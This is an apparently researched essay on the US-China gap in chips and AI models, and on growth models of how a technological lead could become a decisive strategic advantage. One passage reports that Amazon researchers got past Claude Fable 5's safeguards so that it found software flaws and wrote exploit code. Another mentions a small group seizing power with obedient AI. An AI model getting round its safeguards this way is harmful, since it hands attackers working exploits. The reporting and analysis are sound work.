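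Copying American chips was official Soviet policy. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller recounts how Alexander Shokin, the minister in charge of electronics, looked at a Texas Instruments chip under a microscope and told his engineers to reproduce it exactly within three months. Miller argues that copying worked badly for chips, although spies had helped Soviet physicists copy an American atomic bomb. The Soviet Union needed few bombs, and a copied bomb design stayed useful for years. Engineers could see a finished chip's layout but not the temperatures, chemicals and cleaning steps used to make it, and by the time they had worked these out, the Americans were selling better chips.

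Soviet factories also lacked pure enough materials and precise enough machines. From 1949 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced equipment from the Soviet bloc. Soviet agents bought or stole much of it anyway, but smuggled machines came without spare parts or help from the maker's engineers. American defence officials, who had reason to stress the damage, claimed in the mid-1980s that these purchases and thefts had cut the Soviet lag from about ten years to five.

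Dependence on stolen technology also exposed the Soviet Union to sabotage. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, began giving French intelligence thousands of pages on the technology Soviet agents were looking for. Gus Weiss, who worked on the US National Security Council staff, later wrote that the CIA had used this information to get faulty chips into Soviet military equipment.

The Soviet Union lacked the kind of large civilian market that helped American chipmakers improve. According to figures from the economist John Tilton, the US government bought every integrated circuit that American firms sold in 1962, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the price was $2.33 and private customers were buying most of the output. Sales paid for more production, and engineers learned from that production how to raise the yield.

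East Germany shows that a country can make a working chip without being able to mass-produce it. In September 1988 the head of the state firm Carl Zeiss Jena presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of a one-megabit memory chip. Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years, but East Germany never managed to do so before the state collapsed.

### Chinese and Western chips in 2026

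Today the leading chipmakers are TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. China's most advanced chipmaker is SMIC. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), though the number no longer matches any feature on the chip. The table gives the year each company began producing or selling chips of roughly the same class. Intel uses its own names, so its position in the table is approximate.

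| Generation | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | SMIC, to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025, less dense |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 2022 | 2024 | none known |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | none known |

Intel led the industry for decades before it fell behind, and it took until 2025 to roughly catch up. GlobalFoundries, another large American manufacturer, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018 because of the cost.

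SMIC's first 7 nm chips went into bitcoin-mining machines, which use small, simple chips. Phones are a better test because they need complex chips in large numbers. Apple sold a phone with a 7 nm TSMC chip in September 2018, and Huawei, China's leading chip designer, sold one with a 7 nm SMIC chip in August 2023, 59 months later. The gap for 5 nm-class chips was 61 months, from October 2020 to November 2025. By this measure, China has stayed about five years behind. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found that SMIC's 5 nm-class chips packed their transistors less tightly than TSMC's.

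The main obstacle is lithography, the step that prints the circuit on the wafer with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print finer lines. They make this light by firing a laser at some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld permission since 2019. SMIC uses older machines and prints its finest patterns in several passes, which raises costs and the risk of defects.

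Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, which employed former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China knows that the method works and can hire people who have used it, but it has to replace a supply chain in which one German firm, Zeiss, makes the mirrors.

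Chinese output of AI chips is therefore small. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that nearly 40 percent of the newest AI chips Huawei produced worked, up from 20 percent a year before. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. AI chips also need very fast memory, which China struggles to produce. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, and the rest rely on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

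### Who has the computing power

The same article estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China each year and has roughly 16 times as much in total. American companies design the chips, but TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, which is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at its closest point. The gap in total computing power is smaller because China also uses American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

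American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed repeatedly. In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. It tightened the rules a year later and extended them to fast memory in December 2024. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best, if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The US government approved the sales in January 2026. The Chinese government then told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying the chips, to protect its own chip industry.

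Chinese companies have found other ways to get computing power. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, which fall just below the limits in the export rules. Smugglers relabelled restricted chips as an invented brand. Renting matters most, because the rules have not stopped Chinese companies from using chips in foreign data centres that Nvidia is barred from selling to them. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on about 300 rented servers, and planned to fly home with the result.

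Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the number of advanced chips and the supply of memory still limit China's computing power. She grants that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and that cheap power helps it run inefficient chips.

### The gap in AI models is shorter

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. The most direct estimate of the American lead in models comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many tests into a single score. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

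A shorter estimate of four months also appears often in this debate. It comes from Epoch AI, which compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. This is a rough stand-in for comparing the two countries, because the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. But it leaves out closed Chinese models and would count an open American model alongside the Chinese ones.

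The method also favours open models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

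Epoch gives two more reasons the true gap may be larger. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models, and open models tend to do worse on tests their makers have not seen. *How far behind are open models* compared results from public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly during private tests.

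Estimates of the lead can vary by months depending on the tests used. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model was about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to publish, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which was fixed in advance and included non-public tests. CAISI later gave a more favourable assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, rating it about level with an American model from December 2025.

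When American and Chinese models can both solve most of a test's questions, a small difference in their scores may conceal a large one on harder work. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3 percent gap on another test in the autumn, where DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4.

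### What the cyber tests measure

Of the skills these tests measure, attacking computer networks is the closest to a military capability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models. It estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched the best American models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long sequence of steps without help. In one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network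 results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and the simulated networks have no defenders.

AISI warned that its results do not extend to other abilities, and that Chinese models might not repeat the large jump that two American models made in April 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot released that July, did not repeat it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

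### How China stays close with far fewer chips

Chinese models lag by only about seven months despite a sixteenfold gap in computing power, partly because Chinese researchers are skilled at getting more out of each chip. Another reason is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the gap between American and Chinese models.

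A follower that relies on distillation can learn only from models it can access. The lag could grow if American companies kept their best models for internal use during an intelligence explosion, or got better at detecting distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that the lag might reach nine months because of export controls, a crackdown on distillation and the immaturity of China's own chips.

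Even if both sides' models were equally good, the United States could run many more copies. A country with 16 times the computing power can run roughly 16 times as many copies of the same model, or let each one work on a problem for longer. Once AI systems do most of the research, those copies are the research workforce, so a lag of a few months in model quality understates the American lead.

### The export control on Claude Fable 5

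In June 2026 the US government briefly tried to stop foreigners from using an AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to selected partners for defending computer networks. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

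Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding. If the finding is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

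The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a closed model worldwide within hours, because the model runs on the company's computers. It could not have done the same with an open-weight model, since anyone who had downloaded a copy would still have it. A lasting ban on foreign access might also slow distillation, if companies could tell who their users were. But the companies would lose most of their foreign customers, whose payments help fund the next model.

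The eighteen-day shutdown was too short to show any effect on China's lag, but critics quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) argued that it had given Chinese developers time to catch up. The government also saw value in selling the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had approved Fable 5 to "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

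### Do chip controls preserve a lead or speed up self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls point to China's shortage of computing power and to the effect of enforcement. After Washington threatened to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. American customers would also buy the chips that China does not get. Amazon has warned that it will not have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027.

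Opponents argue that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to build what they used to buy. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology. Nvidia would also make a great deal of money from those sales. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the 3 percent figure, has no such stake, but he thinks Chinese progress, including the ability to adapt models to domestic hardware, casts doubt on how useful the controls are.

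China wanted its own chip industry before most of these controls existed. It set up a large state investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the United States banned AI chip exports to it. Beijing's response to the H200 offer suggests that China would keep building its own industry even if sales resumed. The controls probably changed the behaviour of private companies more than that of the state. Huawei had little reason to help SMIC improve until 2020, when American rules cut it off from TSMC, which had made its best chips.

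The Soviet case shows that decades of embargo and a strong wish for independence do not guarantee that a country will catch up. China has much better prospects because it makes a large share of the world's electronics and its chipmakers have demanding civilian customers at home. But it was still about five years behind in chip manufacturing at the end of 2025, after more than a decade of heavy state support.

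Both sides could be right about different periods. Controls reduce the number of chips China has now, while any extra push towards self-sufficiency takes years to produce factories. If a rapid takeoff began before 2030, the present shortage would matter more, because China would enter it with a fraction of America's computing power. If it began in the late 2030s, China might have its own EUV machines by then, in which case the United States could no longer limit its supply of chips.

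## Why does the same lead in time become a larger gap when growth is faster?

Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months. The more American models improve in seven months, the weaker Chinese models are by comparison. A lag in robots, factories or missiles works the same way.

Suppose a leading state's capability starts at C and doubles every D years. After t years it stands at C × 2^(t/D). A rival that follows the same path L years later stands where the leader stood L years ago, at C × 2^((t − L)/D). Dividing the first by the second gives the capability gap:

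gap = 2^(L/D)

L is the lead time and D is the doubling time, in the same unit. The starting level and the date cancel out, so the gap depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead.

| Lead time | Doubling every 30 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.01 times | 1.3 times | 16 times |
| Two years | 1.05 times | 4 times | 17 million times |
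| Four years | 1.10 times | 16 times | 280 trillion times |

The 30-year column roughly matches how fast national economies have grown in recent history. At that pace, a four-year lead, the length of the American nuclear monopoly, makes a state 10 percent stronger than its rival, which the rival could offset with better training or a slightly larger budget. If strength doubles every year, the same lead makes the state 16 times as strong.

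The largest numbers in the table are impossible in practice. One tonne of machines that doubled 48 times would weigh about 280 trillion tonnes, more than 200 times as much as everything people have built, so growth at that speed would reach a limit before then.

The formula also converts a difference in size into a lead time. If two economies both grow 3 percent a year and one is 50 percent larger, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubled every two years and the lead were still 14 years, the larger economy would be 128 times the size of the smaller. But if an invention sped up both economies at the same time and by the same amount, the larger one would stay 50 percent larger. The gap widens only if the smaller economy must reach the leader's current size before it can grow at the leader's current rate.

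### Growth that speeds up as it goes

That condition holds if an economy's growth depends on its own size. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which Tom Davidson wrote for the research group Forethought, argues that full automation would make this so, because a country could then turn extra output into labour as well as machines. Davidson represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

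where Y0 is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate is proportional to output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the next takes two and the one after that takes one. Output would become infinite after eight years, so the equation can describe growth only until some limit slows it down.

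The next table applies the equation to two countries that start with outputs of 1 and 0.8 and do not trade or learn from each other. The leader's output takes four years to double the first time.

| Year | kt | Leader's output | Rival's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 7.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 times |
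| 7.5 | 0.94 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 times |

The rival stays exactly two years behind the leader. For example, the leader reaches an output of 2 in year 4, and the rival reaches it in year 6. The gap in output grows because the leader's output rises by more in each two-year period than in the one before.

The same results follow from a formula. If the leader starts r times as large as its rival and has since grown G-fold, it is now 1 + (r − 1) × G times as large. A small initial advantage therefore becomes large only after a lot of growth. A bloc with 51 percent of world output, facing a rival bloc with the other 49 percent, would be only 1.4 times its rival's size after growing tenfold.

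Davidson thinks the leader would produce nearly everything only if economies eventually doubled every couple of years. He finds it plausible that labour and infrastructure could double in weeks at the limits of technology, but he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

### The comparison with the Great Divergence

Before the Industrial Revolution, most economies had grown at similarly slow rates for centuries. The industrialising countries then pulled away from the rest, a change historians call the Great Divergence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will cause a second one.

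The report mostly leaves aside AI that could do all human work. The studies it collects on more limited AI predict that output will be about 1 to 45 percent higher than it would be without AI, in most cases after about ten years. Even at the highest estimate, the time output takes to double would fall only from 30 years to about 11 or 12, and a four-year lead would then make a country about 1.3 times as productive as its rival. For AI that could do all human work, the report cites a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that growth could reach 45 percent a year. Output would then double in under two years, and a four-year lead would make a country 4.4 times as productive.

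The Council describes the distance between countries' best AI models as "relatively small" because only 11 months separated the first country from the seventh. It also notes in the same report that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every seven months. At that pace, an 11-month lead means the first country's models could handle tasks about three times as long as the seventh's. The Council also estimates that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power in May 2025.

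According to the report, many poorer countries have grown faster than the richest over the past 25 years. They did so partly by adopting existing technology, and neither of the formulas above allows for that.

### What copying does to the gap

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) offered two simple models of how new techniques spread, to explain why educated American farmers took up innovations earlier than others. In the first model, people adopt each technique a fixed number of years after its invention, which amounts to a constant lead time. They thought this unrealistic because people have more reason to adopt new techniques quickly when those techniques are more profitable.

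In their second model, the follower closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance each year. If T is the leader's technology, A is the follower's and c is the copying rate, the follower's technology rises by c × (T − A) a year. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and grows quickly, and its growth slows as it gets closer. Eventually it grows at the leader's rate, g, and stays a constant distance behind. At that point c × (T − A)/A = g, so

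T/A = 1 + g/c

With a copying rate of 5 percent, the follower closes a twentieth of the gap each year. The table shows the size at which the gap settles and how many years behind the follower is at that point.

| Leader's doubling time | Copying rate per year | Steady gap | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 5% | 1.5 times | 16 years |
| 1 year | 5% | 15 times | 4 years |
| 1 year | 150% | 1.5 times | 7 months |

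If the leader's growth speeds up but copying does not, the lead time shrinks from 16 years to 4, yet the gap grows tenfold because each year of lag now puts the follower behind by another factor of two. The gap would reach about 5 times its original size after two years and 10 times after four. If copying and the leader's growth both speed up thirtyfold, the gap does not widen.

This model may overstate how well followers keep up, since it assumes that the countries furthest behind always gain the most from copying. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared it with a version in which a country finds advanced technology harder to adopt the further behind it is. In that version, copying can add at most c to a country's growth rate. If c plus the growth from the country's own innovation is less than the leader's growth rate, the country falls further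 behind without limit.

They tested both versions on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the data favoured the second. Their estimates implied that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. By 1995 the threshold was slightly higher, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below it.

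No serious military rival of the United States is close to those thresholds today. But the estimates come from a period when the leader's productivity grew slowly, and the thresholds rise when the leader grows faster. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year for three decades, one of the fastest catch-ups in history. A leader that doubled every year would be growing 100 percent a year, so a country that copied no faster than China did would fall further behind every year.

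### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson asks whether accelerating growth could let a country gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. In the simplest case, with no trade and no copying, the country with the largest economy grows fastest and ends up with more than 99 percent of world output. He then considers four objections.

Countries that trade with each other can grow like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded with each other, they would grow like an economy three times its size and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

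Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The precedent is weak because Britain started from about 1 percent in 1500, took some four centuries to make the gain, and never produced as much as a tenth of world output. Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Their share is just over half at market exchange rates, but well under half when goods are valued at the same prices everywhere, which comes closer to comparing physical output.

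A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. If America were cut off from ASML's machines, it would have to work out how to make them itself before it could expand its chip production. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep its majority, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also reduce trade gradually, or use the threat of a break to get better terms. But the losses might not be equal. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its production and the others lost none, its share would fall to a third.

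Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that others can copy the leader. The leader has to make each discovery, while others can buy the product and take it apart, or hire people who worked on it. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks even this graph made similar systems much easier to build.

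Trade would spread technology even if nobody stole anything. Suppose American companies had the best AI. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would still be in other countries, and the companies would earn the most by combining their AI with those resources. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban American companies from making very profitable sales, at the risk of losing the customers to Chinese competitors.

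Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing others sets a precedent. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could join and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to start. He doubts that this worry would deter a single country, whose government can stop part of it from breaking away, or a bloc that shares an ideology.

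He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their current chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states. It could also happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the economy.

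The alliance version matters most for rival states because the outcome would then depend on which countries were in the bloc. If such a bloc shut China out, China would face the combined output of North America, Europe and Japan, and would have little chance to copy from any of them. Davidson notes that a Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China led in AI.

### Secrets and head starts

A single laboratory can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can. In 2019 some AI researchers held that if AI developed gradually, with many projects learning from one another, no project could get far enough ahead to dominate. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still put the chance that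 one project would gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

His evidence was how quickly weapons had become obsolete since about 1700. He thought that at several points since then, a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered the world, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, those 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

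These imaginary wars leave out the time it takes to build weapons. The Germany of 1939 would arrive in 1910 with an army and air force it had spent more than six years building. A project four months ahead would have better designs, but only four months to turn them into weapons.

Kokotajlo also argued that a project could stay ahead of a world that was inventing more than it did. In his model, each project can use every published idea as well as those it keeps secret, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, discovers more and extends its lead. He expected leaks and spying to continue at roughly their present pace while research became much faster. He thought a coalition of other countries sharing their research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, and would in effect be another project that might win.

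He later withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose one project has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds ten new ideas a year, it is ten years behind. If research becomes ten times faster, the rival is only one year behind with the same 100 ideas to find.

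Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader gets 90 percent of its new ideas from published research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

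If growth becomes ten times faster and the lead becomes ten times shorter, the ratio of the lead to the doubling time (L/D) stays the same, and so does the gap. Faster growth widens the gap only if the lead shrinks proportionally less than the doubling time does.

Kokotajlo's review concludes that a lead is likely to survive only if the leader produces a large part of the world's progress. He guessed that producing 30 percent of the strategically important research would probably be enough at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. This favours states over companies, since a government can bring many laboratories together under one set of secrecy rules. Christiano had doubted that a company could get so far ahead, but he agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

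Kokotajlo and Davidson have since disagreed about how fast rivals could copy during an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo argues that people would still take months or years to dissect a new product, even if AI were inventing them at 100 times the human pace. By the time they had copied one, it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder once AI systems did the secret work, because there would be no human researchers to recruit as spies.

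Davidson replies that the rivals would have AI too. Companies in Germany, for example, might rent American AI or use Chinese AI that was a few months behind. He sees no reason why AI should speed up copying less than invention, since copiers have more clues to start from. He thinks spying accounts for only a small part of the spread of technology, and that companies reveal more by publishing and selling.

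Kokotajlo and Davidson are imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo has in mind a country with superintelligent AI whose rivals have none, or have much weaker systems. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, AI research eventually moves so fast that a project six months behind is working at about a hundredth of the leader's speed. Davidson grants that in such a world Germany might be unable to catch up by using Chinese AI. But he expects AI progress to slow eventually. Others would then get systems about as good, perhaps before most of the new factories were built. Kokotajlo thinks the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry by then.

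Existing cases support Davidson on some technologies and Kokotajlo on others. Distillation helps Chinese companies copy American AI within months, which supports Davidson as long as the leader sells access. Soviet copies of American chips were always out of date, which supports Kokotajlo on products that are hard to manufacture.

They also disagree about how much a leader would need from everyone else. Davidson thinks a company like ASML could wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo expects the leader to buy the company, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch. He believes a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he concedes that the United States would probably catch up fast if it had more than ten times as much computing power as Israel.

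Davidson considered an even more extreme case, in which a single company outgrows the world. He supposed it had $1 trillion of machinery, against $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and nine months before anyone matched its AI. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, its machinery would have to double every month. He expected a doubling time of about a year when AI first matches people at all work, which would give the company less than one doubling. He later thought its chances were better, though he would still bet against it. He changed his view because the machinery would need to double that fast only after an intelligence explosion had made the company's AI far more capable.

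### When growth levels off

A gap can never be larger than the total growth that produced it. If rapid growth lasts for only three doublings before land, energy or materials run short, a leader with a four-year lead and a one-year doubling time will be at most 8 times as strong as its rival, rather than the 16 times that four doublings would give.

The gap also closes if the rival can keep growing to the same limit. In the simplest case, the leader stops suddenly and the rival continues along the same path, catching up after exactly L years. With a four-year lead, the leader would then be much stronger for four years, but its advantage would be shrinking. A government that knew this would be under pressure to use its advantage while it lasted.

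A leading country might gain a lasting advantage by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson suggests that a country with 90 percent of world output could claim a similar share of the energy and materials in space. Other countries might later match its technology but would have far less energy and material to use it on. He leaves open whether a country with only 60 percent of output could take nearly everything by getting there first.

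A state with twice its rival's economic output also does not necessarily have twice the military power. China's output was several times Britain's when the First Opium War began in 1839, yet China lost. A poorer state can also spend a larger share of its output on its forces. If the leader spends 3 percent, a rival with half its output can match it by spending 6 percent. A rival with a sixteenth of its output would have to spend 48 percent, which countries have done only in total war. If the leader then raised its share to 7 percent, that rival could not match it even by spending everything it produced.

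## How fast could automated manufacturing grow?

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, who studies catastrophic risks at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a fully automated economy would double about once a year. He assumes that AI can do every job people do now and that factories otherwise keep using today's methods. By comparison, China's economy doubled about every seven years at the height of its boom.

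The growth would come from industries supplying one another. Robots dig ore and smelt it into steel. Other robots shape the steel into machine tools, which cut parts for more robots. Some of the new robots work in the mines and mills, while others put up buildings and install machines in them. Each round leaves more mines, mills, tools and robots for the next. No robot has to copy itself, as long as the industries together can make everything they use.

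Today's factories can make everything a new factory needs except workers, so extra factories would stand idle. Binder explains in his essay for AI Frontiers that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If robots could staff new factories, a country could usefully reinvest far more of its output.

### What the American tables imply

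The US government regularly surveys what each industry buys from the others. The resulting input-output tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union. Binder took the tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and added data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

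From these he calculated the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest everything they produce. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the output of each industry. A is the materials and services that production uses up, D is the equipment that wears out, and K is the buildings and equipment that each dollar of yearly output requires. The growth rate, g, is highest for one mix of industries.

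Suppose there were only one industry, with $100 million of factories that make $100 million of goods a year. If $40 million of those goods are used as materials and $10 million replace worn-out equipment, the remaining $50 million can become new factories. The industry then grows at a rate g of 0.5 a year, and its doubling time is 0.69/g, or about 17 months.

The table gives Binder's results as doubling times in months. Each row adds one more obstacle to those above it. "Wartime" means running every plant around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, and "nonstop" means running them with no stops at all.

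| Assumptions | Today's hours | Full shifts | Wartime | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction takes time | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 28 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but machines would still need to cool down. It would then double in 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything, and in 15 to 26 months if it did not. Using coarser tables for other industrial countries, he found doubling times mostly between one and two years.

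He assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000. If it worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The price is realistic. The research firm IDC put the average price of humanoids sold in the first half of 2026 at $29,600, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* (2026). But those robots cannot yet do most factory jobs.

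The cost of the computers is much less certain. Binder relies on an estimate that a computer needs about 10^15 operations a second to match a human brain, but the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If robots cost ten times as much as he assumes and the work took ten times as much computing, the wartime doubling time would rise from 11 to 18 months. He claims that a tenfold increase in these costs would make no significant difference, which seems inconsistent with his own figures.

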